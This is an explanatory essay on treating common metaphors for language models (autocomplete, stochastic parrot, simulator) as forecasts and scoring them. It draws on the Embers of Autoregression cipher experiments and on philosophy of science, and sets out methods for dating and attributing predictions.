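# Scoring metaphors for language models as forecasts when their users can reinterpret them

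## Metaphors for language models and why anyone would score them

People usually explain large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by comparing them with something more familiar. Some call a language model autocomplete, after the phone-keyboard feature that suggests the next word. Others call it a stochastic parrot or a simulator. Each of these metaphors, or framings, describes the model in terms of something else and guides what people expect of it. Scoring a metaphor means comparing the expectations people drew from it with what language models later did, as one might check a weather forecaster's past forecasts against the weather.

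Weather forecasts are easy to score because forecasters publish a number for a particular day. People who call a language model autocomplete seldom make predictions that specific. More often they see a result and then say it confirms what they thought all along. This kind of after-the-fact claim is called a retrodiction. Some retrodictions are sound, but nobody can tell them from the unsound ones without checking what people said beforehand.

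### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" 90% and spread the other 10% over thousands of alternatives. To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A whole page comes out of this loop, one token at a time. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

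P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of existing text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a penalty. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Paris", the penalty is about 0.11 for a model that gave it 90% and about 4.6 for a model that gave it 1%. Forecasting researchers score human forecasters with the same formula.

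*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of a language model to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949, and describes the decades in which language models served as parts of speech recognisers and translation systems. It defines a language model by its training alone, as a system that learns to predict strings. The definition covers a table of word counts as well as GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. It doesn't specify what a system has to learn in order to predict well, and much of the disagreement over metaphors is about that. For example, a system needs only memory to finish a nursery rhyme, but to finish a long multiplication it needs either a memory of that particular sum or some way to calculate it.

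A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. They show it examples of good replies and then use reinforcement learning, in which people or programs grade the model's answers and the developers adjust it to make highly graded answers more likely. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the grade, such as whether a program runs. The finished assistant still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect both what people tend to write and which answers were graded highly.

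The difference between base models and post-trained assistants matters for any metaphor that people coined with base models in mind. Somebody who says "it only imitates text from the internet, so the assistant cannot do better than the internet" assumes, without saying so, that post-training adds nothing of substance. A bridging assumption is an extra premise like this one, needed to get from a metaphor to a prediction about a particular system. It may be true or false independently of the metaphor.

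### Autocomplete, parrot, simulator

The autocomplete metaphor has no single author. It accurately describes the loop above, and many engineers use it without meaning to belittle the models. But it also reminds people of the phone keyboard, which most know as handy and rather shallow.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from the 2021 paper. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage at the start of an interview with the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper. The passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random according to some probability distribution. Bender uses the word to answer the common complaint that models write sentences nobody has written before. In her account, parroting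 need not be verbatim. She also says that the noun was not ideal, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives, and that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the image.

Most of the 2021 paper is about other things, such as the energy used in training and the biases in text collected from the web. Bender recalls that she and her co-authors thought they were "on thin ice" with the parrot passage, because in late 2020 hardly anyone used language models to generate text for people to read. ChatGPT changed that two years later, and the phrase "stochastic parrot" spread with it. The American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT". An account of the vote in *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes the phrase as one sceptics use to point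 out that the models cannot understand language.

The pseudonymous author janus introduced the simulator metaphor in a 2022 essay, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Until then, writers on AI safety had sorted future systems into a few types, such as agents that pursue goals and oracles that answer questions truthfully. A base model fits neither type, since it will continue a villain's speech as readily as an encyclopaedia entry. janus proposed calling the model a simulator and the characters and scenes in its text simulacra. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, so the student's failure is not a failure of physics. Similarly, on this view, a wrong answer is evidence about the character that the prompt called up, and rather little evidence about what the model could produce under another prompt. The essay also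 makes some claims about where such systems would lead.

The "autocomplete" and "simulator" metaphors both start from the fact that training rewards predicting the next token. People who say "autocomplete" tend to infer that models can't become very capable, since they think a device that guesses words will not get far with anything that needs thought, while people who say "simulator" tend to infer that models can become highly capable. They reason that a device that could continue any text well would have to continue a good physicist's text well too. The fact about training doesn't settle which inference is right, so the expectations must depend on other premises, which people usually leave unstated.

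### One explanation for every result

Suppose a company tests a language model's planning by asking it to seat twelve wedding guests at three tables, with feuding guests at different tables, and the model succeeds. Anna, who thinks of language models as autocomplete, is unimpressed. She says the web is full of seating puzzles and the model completed a familiar pattern. Ben, who thinks of language models as simulators, is pleased. He says the prompt called for a careful planner and the model simulated one.

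A month later the company tries a harder version with forty guests, and the model seats two enemies side by side. Anna says this happened because the model has only patterns and no understanding. Ben says real planners make mistakes with forty guests, so a faithful simulation of a planner will too.

Any of the four explanations could be true, but Anna's view fitted the pass and the failure equally well, and so did Ben's. A metaphor is elastic if people can interpret it to fit opposite results. The usual measure of how strongly a result supports one view over a rival is the probability assigned to it beforehand under the first view, divided by the probability assigned under the second. If Anna and Ben would each have put the chance of a pass at about one half, this ratio is 1, and neither a pass nor a failure should move a bystander towards either of them. If Anna had predicted a 90% chance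 of failure with forty guests and Ben 30%, the failure would have favoured her view by three to one.

An elastic metaphor can still be useful. Ben's picture might well help him write a better prompt for the next attempt, but he cannot count the failed seating plan as confirmation of that picture.

### Why it is worth the trouble

Metaphors for language models are worth scoring because people act on them. *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs* lists a public lecture that Bender gave in November 2024, "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot". There the metaphor is a reason not to use the system as a source of information, since on this view it only strings words together. Someone who thinks of the model as a simulator might instead advise describing an expert in the prompt and then taking the reply more seriously. A hospital or school choosing between these policies needs to know how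 often each metaphor has led people to expect the right thing.

A metaphor can lead people to expect too little of a language model or too much, and both errors can do harm. A manager who thinks of a capable model as "mere autocomplete" may leave it with access to files and accounts that it should not have. Another manager who expects a well-prompted model to perform like a competent lawyer may file a brief without checking the citations. Neither can tell how far to rely on a metaphor from how vivid it is, and the times when a vivid metaphor fit are easy to remember.

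### The objection that metaphors do not predict

Some users of both metaphors would object to scoring them at all. They say a metaphor is an aid to thought, and that anyone who grades it like a forecast misunderstands its purpose.

Defenders of the simulator framing treat the text so far as the state of a small world, and the model as the rule that advances that state by one token. The framing does not imply anything about how the model computes that token, including whether the network contains a working copy of the person whose words it continues. It is useful because it keeps people from treating one character's beliefs as the model's. Critics answer that this claim rules out very little, since a chess program also advances a state step by step, and people learn little about it by calling it a simulator. Defenders can fairly reply that a chess program learns to win, whereas a base model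 learns to match its data, so only the base model can pick up a beginner's game and keep playing like a beginner.

That reply already contains a prediction. Some defenders go further and offer a rule for guessing what a base model will write. The forecaster asks what sort of real process most probably produced the text so far, and what that process would write next. One can test the rule by applying it to a hundred prompts and counting the correct guesses. So the framing can yield forecasts, at least for base models, when somebody uses it that way.

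The parrot metaphor can be defended by appealing to its purpose. The 2021 paper warns that readers "impute meaning where there is none" and take machine-made text for someone's considered words. Bender and colleagues record Bender saying that the metaphor was meant to make this vivid, and that to say a language model has no inner life is "just a description". Bender and Inie (2026) continue the campaign in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They argue that humanising language makes it harder to discuss what these systems do and whether to use them, and they recommend wording that attributes agency to people. If the parrot is a corrective of this sort, no benchmark result could count against it, because it is advice about how to treat language models and not a prediction of how they will perform.

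This is a reasonable account of one use of the phrase, but not of every use, even in that interview. One of the interviewers read out a remark by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who had told Stanford students to have a language model clone TikTok, write the program in 30 seconds and publish it. Bender replied that the remark "betrays a complete ignorance about how large language models work", and added, "No, you can't instruct it to do that for you." She infers what a language model cannot do from what kind of thing it is. Her claim, dated 20 October 2024, can be checked, and its truth does not depend on why anyone coined the metaphor.

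Anyone who says "it is only autocomplete, so it will never do X" has also made a forecast. Someone who uses a metaphor purely to interpret doesn't have to make forecasts, and failed tests should not count against them, but they should get no credit for prediction either. For example, they can't tell critics that the parrot metaphor was never meant to predict anything and then claim that a model's mistake proves the metaphor right.

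### What exactly gets the score

"Autocomplete" and "simulator" therefore cannot have scores of their own, because it is people who make predictions when they use these words to say what will or will not happen. People can also use the same word for opposite purposes. Bender recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". If people are parrots too, the label does not imply that models must fall short of human ability, so someone who took it from Altman would expect quite different things from someone who took it from the 2021 paper. The meaning has not settled since. Salvaggio (2026), in a close reading of the original passage, calls it "an increasingly contested analogy" and notes that Bender and Margaret Mitchell, two of the paper's authors, both published updates on it that year.

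A scorer can grade a metaphor only as a named person used it on a known date, about a particular kind of system. Even then, some of that person's expectations don't follow from the metaphor. Bender says that she and her co-authors did not foresee the public's appetite for synthetic text and doubted that people would want to do much with it. That mistake was about customers, and it should not count against the parrot metaphor, because the idea of stitching words together without meaning does not imply that people will dislike the result.

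The Schmidt exchange shows how much work remains once the person and the date are fixed. Bender spoke in the present tense, about the models of 2024, and a scorer who adds "and never will" has changed her claim. Schmidt's instruction also bundled several demands together. A model that wrote a working video app in an hour would meet one of them, miss the 30 seconds, and leave TikTok's users where they were. The scorer has to settle such matters before looking at the outcome, which is why the steps of a scoring come in a fixed order:

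1. Choose the person and the statement, and write down the reading, meaning the one definite claim that the metaphor makes in that use. List the bridging assumptions next to it.
2. Establish when the person said it and whether the result was already out. Only a dated prediction, one with proof that it came first, goes forward. Published lists of tasks that models supposedly cannot do are a good source of these, and so are public bets.
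3. Fix the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the prediction came true, and then judge the outcome by them.
4. Compare what the person says now with what they said then, and decide whether any change is an open revision or a quiet reinterpretation.
5. Calculate the score, with a charge for vagueness, and set it beside a baseline: the score of some simple rival, such as a forecaster who answers 50% to everything.

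## Turning a metaphor into claims that can be checked

Suppose Anna agrees to let someone score her autocomplete view before the next seating test. The word "autocomplete" is too vague to score on its own, so the scorer first lists what she might mean by it. Anna may mean only that the model writes one token at a time. She may mean that it can't produce anything far from its training text, or that it will do badly whenever the right answer is odd-looking text. Or she may mean that it doesn't understand what a feud is, however well it seats the guests.

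Next, the scorer marks each reading as empirical or definitional. A reading is empirical if some possible observation would count against it, and definitional if it follows from how the speaker uses words. The claim about one token at a time describes how engineers built the system, and everyone in the debate already accepts it, so it can't earn Anna any credit. The claim about understanding is empirical if Anna can name a test of understanding that a model might pass. If she thinks nothing a machine did could amount to understanding, the claim is definitional, and the scorer can't check it even though she may well be right.

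Each empirical reading then needs a result that would count against it and the bridging assumptions that connect it to that result. For example, the claim that the model can't produce anything far from its training text implies that it will fail the forty-guest puzzle only if the training text contains no similar puzzle and post-training hasn't taught the model to search through arrangements. Anna might accept that correct plans for 18 out of 20 newly written puzzles would count against the claim. If she can't think of any result that would, the scorer should treat the claim as definitional after all.

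The more readings Anna lists, the more likely it is that one of them will fit whatever happens. But once she has written the list down, she can't add to it after the test.

### Where an analogy's predictions come from

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divides analogies into three parts, using physicists' comparison of a gas to a swarm of billiard balls as an example. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, such as the fact that balls and molecules both move and collide. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the fact that billiard balls have colours and molecules do not. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of billiard balls that nobody has yet looked for in molecules. New predictions can come only from the neutral analogy. A physicist who takes the comparison seriously expects some of these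 untested properties to turn up in the gas, and can look for them.

The same division works for the phone keyboard. A keyboard and a language model both rank possible next words, and both learned to do so from text. One known difference is that the keyboard leaves the choice of word to the typist. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, nobody could be sure whether much larger word predictors would share the keyboard's inability to follow a plan, so anyone who said then that they would was taking a risk. Properties leave the neutral group as results come in, so a scorer has to sort them as of the date of the statement. Someone who says in 2026 that models sometimes invent references, just as one would expect of autocomplete, is citing a similarity that everybody already knew about.

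Hesse's scheme doesn't explain why people pick out some untested properties and ignore others. The psychologist Dedre Gentner offered an explanation in "Structure-Mapping" (1983). In her account, people who hear an analogy match the relations within one thing to those within the other and mostly disregard surface features. If they are told that an atom is like the solar system, they match electrons circling the nucleus to planets circling the sun, but they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow. They prefer connected relations, especially causal ones, and once enough of a connected set matches, they carry over the rest. What they carry over is only a hypothesis, which Gentner and her colleagues call a candidate inference.

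An old phone keyboard loses track of what a message is about because it uses only the last few words. A person who compares a language model to the keyboard is liable to expect the same failure without checking whether the model shares its cause. A model that uses thousands of earlier words doesn't, so the analogy gives no support for expecting the failure, though the model may still lose track for some other reason. Writing out the cause of an expected behavior is therefore a good way to find bridging assumptions. Gentner's account also helps explain why people draw opposite expectations from one metaphor, since they may carry over different sets of relations.

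### When a prediction fails

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general, and philosophers now speak of the Duhem-Quine problem. If R is a reading, B₁ to Bₙ are its bridging assumptions and O is the predicted result, then a prediction has the form:

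(R and B₁ and … and Bₙ) implies O

If O doesn't happen, at least one premise is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Someone who wants to keep R can always reject one of the Bs instead.

When a theory's prediction fails, people are sometimes right to keep the theory and blame another assumption. When Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, they kept the laws and blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets. In 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, and some astronomers blamed another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory of gravity.

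A scorer can limit this problem, though not eliminate it, by asking beforehand how confident the forecaster is in each premise. Suppose Anna gives her reading a probability of 60% and its one bridging assumption 90%, and regards the two as independent. She thinks the model is certain to fail if both hold, and has an even chance of failing otherwise. If the model succeeds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, lowers the probability of her reading from 60% to 13%. If she had given the bridging assumption only 50%, the same success would have lowered it to 43%. A less certain assumption therefore protects her reading more when the forecast is wrong, but it also reduces the confidence with which she can forecast failure, in this case from 77% to 65%.

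In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) treats the result as hard to reconcile with easy scepticism. Anyone who had said that a word predictor could never do this can reply that reinforcement learning had made the model more than a word predictor. That reply is fair if they had limited their claim to base models. Otherwise, it replaces their original claim with a narrower one that no longer covers the assistants most people use.

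### Seven claims under one label

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, identifies at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot", and rates how well each one held up at first and how well it holds up now. The last column of the table below adds the kind of result that might count against each claim.

| Name in the post | Claim | At first | Now | What might count against it |
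|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only follows statistics of which tokens come after which | Never alive | Dead | Evidence of internal states that do more than this |
| Optimization-artifact | Its competence is brittle pattern-matching | Wounded | Ill or dead | Steady accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem |
| Unreasoning | It has the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning | Alive | Ill or dead | Finding the right process, if someone says what that is |
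| Frozen | It cannot genuinely update its beliefs | Alive | Dead | Lasting use of new information, if that counts as updating |
| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Alive | Ill | Persistent pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it |
| Social normative | It cannot answer for what it says, so it takes no part in reasoning | Alive | Caged and unkillable | Nothing about its abilities |
| Spiritual | It lacks some non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Immortal but incorporeal | Unkillable | Nothing |

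The author considers the Markovian and frozen claims refuted, the next three weakened, perhaps fatally, and the social and spiritual claims immune to evidence. The social claim is immune because a society decides whether to hold a system accountable. Better engineering therefore can't refute the claim, but the claim also isn't evidence that a model reasons badly.

The author adds that critics who mean different things can all say "stochastic parrot" and sound as if they agree. The author calls this a "conflationary alliance", a term borrowed from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. One critic thinks the models are simple, and another wants somebody to be accountable for them. They would change their minds on different evidence, but the shared phrase lets a critic who loses on one claim switch to another without saying so.

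One commenter objects to the list, seeing no reason to think that the 2021 paper ever made the Markovian claim. The paper describes "big steps" between models that count word sequences and current ones, and on this commenter's reading it asserts only that a language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. That is correct for base models, but the commenter thinks it no longer applies after post-training. The Markovian claim is also more ambiguous than the verdict "dead" suggests. A Markov chain is any process whose next step depends only on its present state, so a language model is one if the state is all the text it can take in at once. The claim is false if it means that the model is a table of word counts. A scorer would have to record these two readings separately, the first as trivially true and the second as refuted.

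The same commenter thinks the list leaves out an important claim, often called grounding, that a system that has encountered only text has no connection to the things the words refer to. Some people describe this as the lack of a body, others as the lack of senses. The post mentions the problem in a footnote but doesn't give it its own row.

The commenter's last objection, which concerns the whole scheme, is that one should ask whether a claim is descriptive or prescriptive before classifying it. Linguists once theorised that only speakers who share a social setting could understand language. As a description, the theory can be tested, and the commenter thinks language models have provided evidence against it. As a rule for using the word "understand", it can't be refuted by anything a model does. This is the same split between empirical and definitional claims, and it appears within most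 rows of the table. For example, the post argues against the frozen claim partly by pointing out that models use new information in a prompt. A critic who replies that only a change to the model's parameters counts as updating has made the claim partly definitional, though a system that changes its own parameters could still refute it. The post cites a recent dissertation as a source on such systems. Another commenter, who had only skimmed it, thought it was mainly about making synthetic training text and automating AI research, and suggested other papers as a better fit.

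The unreasoning claim may be stronger than "ill or dead" suggests. A Quanta Magazine essay fully acknowledges the mathematical result of May 2026 but still calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled". The result is strong evidence against the claim if reasoning means reaching correct conclusions on unfamiliar problems, but if reasoning means a particular internal process, the result is weak evidence until someone specifies that process. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does specify one, the explicit manipulation of symbols, and the post credits him with a view that evidence could overturn.

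The post is most useful to a scorer as a list of claims, because its verdicts are one writer's judgement after the event and it sets no threshold for calling a claim "dead" rather than "ill". But the first commenter recalls a claim that anybody could score, from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

### From next-word prediction to three predictions

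*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, October 2024) starts from next-word prediction, technically called autoregression, as the autocomplete metaphor does, but draws much more from it. The paper asks what problem a system developed to solve and what habits it would have picked up in solving it. It compares these habits to human back pain, which people suffer because they walk on two legs with a mammalian body plan that evolved for four. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as a computational-level analysis, which starts from the task a system performs and sets aside its internal mechanisms.

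Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The model has to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule that is the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well the coded text fits a proposed message. The second is how probable the message is as a piece of text, whatever the code. Only one message fits the coded text, so for a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every other message, and the second makes no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely perfect. If its estimate of the first factor is above zero for wrong messages, it can choose a wrong message that is common enough.

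In one example from the paper, GPT-4 decoded a coded sentence with the words "were chanted for security reasons", referring to some names, as "were changed for security reasons". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letters favour "chanted" by nine to one, but "changed" is a hundred times more probable in that sentence. Combining the two gives odds of about eleven to one for "changed".

McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Models should do better when the correct output is probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. They should also do better on tasks that are common on the internet than on equally simple rare ones, because a model trained on few examples of a task will make noisier estimates. The probability of the input should matter less often, because networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones. It should matter mainly when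 a task requires the model to have seen that exact input in training.

The bridging assumptions are fairly easy to find. The authors state the main one, a conjecture that next-word training shapes a finished assistant more than the later instruction tuning does because it lasts much longer. They also need a substitute for the training data, which the companies keep private. The authors therefore used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable each text was, and counted how often the tasks appear in public collections of web text.

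### How the predictions fared

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, including decoding ciphers, reversing lists of words and counting. They chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes, because perfect scores wouldn't show what makes a task harder. For the sentence tasks, they took probable sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They replaced some words with unexpected ones to make less probable sentences, then shuffled most of the words in those to make improbable ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". A person who knows how to undo a cipher can decode any of these sentences by the same steps.

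GPT-4's accuracy differed a good deal between the paired conditions:

| What differed | Task | More probable or common case | Less probable or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

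The researchers then tried all 25 possible shifts. The most common in web text are 1, the simplest example; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on these and under 3% on every other shift. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts but still scored highest on 13. The mistakes also fit the derivation. Given a message about a university professor encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be", as one might expect from a system that can't decode the message and produces probable text instead.

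Some comparisons showed little or no difference. Claude 3 formed acronyms about equally well whether or not the answer was probable, and Gemini 1.0 scored zero on shift ciphers throughout, so those cipher results aren't evidence for or against the prediction. Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks, as the authors had expected. It had a large effect on the task of giving public figures' birthdays, where nobody can work out the answer from the name.

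*Embers of Autoregression* (2023 preprint) could not separate the effects of input and output probability in one article-swapping analysis because the two rose and fell together so closely. It therefore used four versions of the task, some with a grammatical input and some with a grammatical output. Models did best when the output was the grammatical one.

The preprint came out in September 2023. It published the predictions together with the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so readers have to trust the authors about which came first. Claude 3 and Llama 3 appeared in 2024, so the predictions certainly came before the results for those models.

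### Why these predictions were risky

A risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the idea behind it were wrong. Someone who thought GPT-4 had simply learned how shift ciphers work would have expected roughly equal accuracy at every shift. McCoy and colleagues expected peaks at particular shifts, which they could identify by counting words on web pages. If the shifts had ranked at random, 1, 3 and 13 would have had a 1 in 2,300 chance of taking the top three places.

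Random ranking is a weak baseline. Small shifts may be easier for other reasons, so the peak at 13 is the most informative result. But in a 26-letter alphabet, shifting by 13 forwards or backwards gives the same result, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. That could explain some of the gap between 13 and 12, but not why GPT-4 did reasonably well at computing (9/5)x + 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, and poorly at (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use.

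"It is only autocomplete" could not have failed in this way. Its users could have explained the 51% and 13% by saying that the model falls back on familiar phrases. If GPT-4 had scored the same on both kinds of sentence, they could have said that it shuffles symbols without noticing whether they make sense. The metaphor could fail only once somebody added the steps linking training to noisy estimates, and those estimates to a pattern of errors.

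A scorer should also record the limits of the paper's claims. They are comparative, of the form "X is harder than Y for language models", so a rise in overall accuracy doesn't refute them. That is reasonable, and the paper says so plainly. But it also argues that any setting with the predicted gap supports its claims, even if models get everything right in other settings. On that reading, the claims would be very hard to refute, because somebody can nearly always find a setting with a gap. A fair test would fix the models, prompts and items first, then count equal accuracy on X and Y as a miss if that accuracy is well short of perfect.

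The results also don't favour autocomplete over every other metaphor. The authors note that any system that models the statistics of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. Someone who thinks of a language model as a simulator would also expect it to drift towards probable text. The results count against the idea that these models applied the cipher's rule as a computer program would, but they are consistent with both the autocomplete and simulator metaphors.

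### Reasoning models and later tests

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was a good test of the bridging assumption about training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in a hidden chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1 on a selection of the earlier tasks, leaving out those that were too expensive to run.

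o1 was still more accurate when the correct output was more probable. On the shift cipher, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and the other three tasks used for this comparison showed the same tendency. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but scores near 100% could hide a gap, so the authors made two of the tasks harder. The gap reappeared in both. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much better than into reverse order. With less probable messages, it also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12.

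Counting the tokens a model uses while thinking can also reveal a difference between tasks when accuracy is too close to 100% to show one. o1 formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Three of the five pairs of tasks showed almost no difference in token use.

These results support the authors' prediction about output probability, published a year earlier, but give less support to their general approach. In the introduction to the o1 study, they wrote that training for reasoning might make the model less prone to these errors, but that the errors might also remain because o1 had probably learned next-word prediction as well. In the conclusion, they found the approach consistent with both the improvement and the remaining errors. A scorer could give credit for predicting the slope in the cipher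 results but not much for this explanation, since the authors never said how large an improvement to expect.

*CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems for language models, found that models generally decrypt structured text better than less structured text. The paper interprets this as a sign that models rely on what language usually looks like instead of strictly following the cipher's rules. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on decoding seven-letter words across all 25 shifts. Asked to reason step by step with only a brief description of the task, Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right, GPT-4o 80%, and the reasoning model o3-mini 98% at its highest effort setting. Because the test used only probable words, these results show how far decoding has improved but not whether improbable words are still harder.

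No one seems to have fully repeated the original experiments on the leading models of 2026, and some of the old tasks would no longer be hard enough. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting check on six models, whose pooled accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models answered all 500 questions correctly in both conditions. The paper classes these two as untestable rather than as evidence that reasoning makes no difference. Anyone who repeats the cipher experiments on such models will have to treat perfect scores the same way and find messages difficult enough to produce some errors.

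## Establishing what was said before the result

Anyone can check that McCoy and colleagues made their cipher predictions before the results for later models. Most people who say they predicted a result can offer only their memory of expecting it or an old post that sounds similar. Before treating such a claim as a dated prediction, a scorer has to find the original words, show when they became public, and work out whose view they expressed.

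### Searching without picking winners

Anyone who starts from a striking result and looks back for a sentence that resembles it will probably find one. Suppose a blogger has published 200 loose speculations about language models, each with an independent 2% chance of resembling the next big surprise. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A match is therefore very weak evidence of the blogger's foresight until somebody has checked the other 199.

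The remedy is to write down a search rule before looking for forecasts. For Anna, the rule might cover everything she posted under her own name from January 2023 until the day before the seating test. The scorer searches these posts for "autocomplete", "next word", and phrases people use when they forecast, such as "will never" and "won't be able to". The scorer then lists every sentence in which she says what a language model will or won't do, whether or not the forecast came true.

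The search terms shouldn't come from the result. A search for "seating plan" would find the post in which Anna was right about weddings but not the one in which she was wrong about chess. The search has to find the wrong predictions too, because nobody else collects them. If Anna made 20 predictions and got 10 right, an admirer who remembers eight of the right ones and two of the wrong ones will report a success rate of 80% in good faith.

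The scorer has to search Ben's posts the same way as Anna's, using his metaphor in place of hers and covering the same period with the same effort. If a search finds nothing, the scorer can report only that, because people also make predictions over lunch, in private messages and in posts they later delete. Those predictions get no credit. This is hard on some honest forecasters, but otherwise the scorer would have to take everybody's word for what they predicted.

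### Proving a date

The date at the top of a web page is usually the day its author first published it, and the author may have rewritten the text since. An archived copy is better evidence. For example, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated snapshots of web pages, which show that a particular wording was public by a particular day. Preprint servers and some forums keep every version of a text, which works about as well if the scorer cites the specific version.

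A forecaster who wants to keep a prediction secret for a while can publish its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the text. Anyone who later receives the text can run the formula and check that the strings match. Nobody can feasibly work out a long text from its hash, but people could guess a short one, so a short prediction needs some random characters added. Publishing the hash proves that the prediction existed by then. However, a forecaster could publish hashes of fifty conflicting predictions and reveal only the one that came true, so a scorer should count the unrevealed ones as misses.

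The result needs a date too, because researchers, their colleagues and their friends often know it months before publication. A prediction by one of these people counts only if they made it before they could have heard the result.

### Whose prediction was it?

Bender and Koller's claim about "Three plus five equals" appeared in 2020, a year before the phrase "stochastic parrot". Their image was an octopus that taps into an undersea cable and learns to imitate two people's messages without ever seeing the things they write about. The claim belongs in Bender's record, and it rests on much the same reading as the parrot, that a system trained only on text doesn't learn meaning. But because the claim came first, a scorer would be wrong to list it as something people inferred from the word "parrot".

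People often credit or blame a metaphor for predictions made by critics of language models who never used it. François Chollet, a computer scientist and long-standing sceptic, has compared a language model to a database of small programs that a prompt looks up. If he forecasts that models will fail at unfamiliar puzzles, the result shouldn't count for or against people who say "stochastic parrot".

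Sorting people by the words they use can also go wrong. In *Goodbye, Shoggoth* (2024), Roger Dearnaley defends the simulator view with a new image, in which the base model is a magic stage and the characters it produces are animatronic dolls. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that many AI researchers use as a picture of a base model.) He calls the stage "an auto-complete simulator". A keyword search would group Dearnaley with Anna, though he expects mostly what Ben expects. He also credits part of the image, a puppeteer, to Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, so a scorer would have to check which of them made any prediction that depends on it.

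A scorer can handle most of these cases by asking how closely the record ties the person, the metaphor and the prediction together:

| What the record shows | Where the prediction counts |
|---|---|
| The person gave the metaphor as the reason for the prediction | In that person's record, under that reading of the metaphor |
| The person used the metaphor elsewhere but gave a different reason here | In that person's record, but not as a prediction from the metaphor |
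| Only other people connect the prediction with the metaphor | In the forecaster's own record, and in the others' only if they endorsed it before the result |

### Why memory isn't good enough

Asking Anna what she had expected would be much easier, but she might answer honestly and still be wrong, because knowing how something turned out changes how likely it seems to have been. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003).

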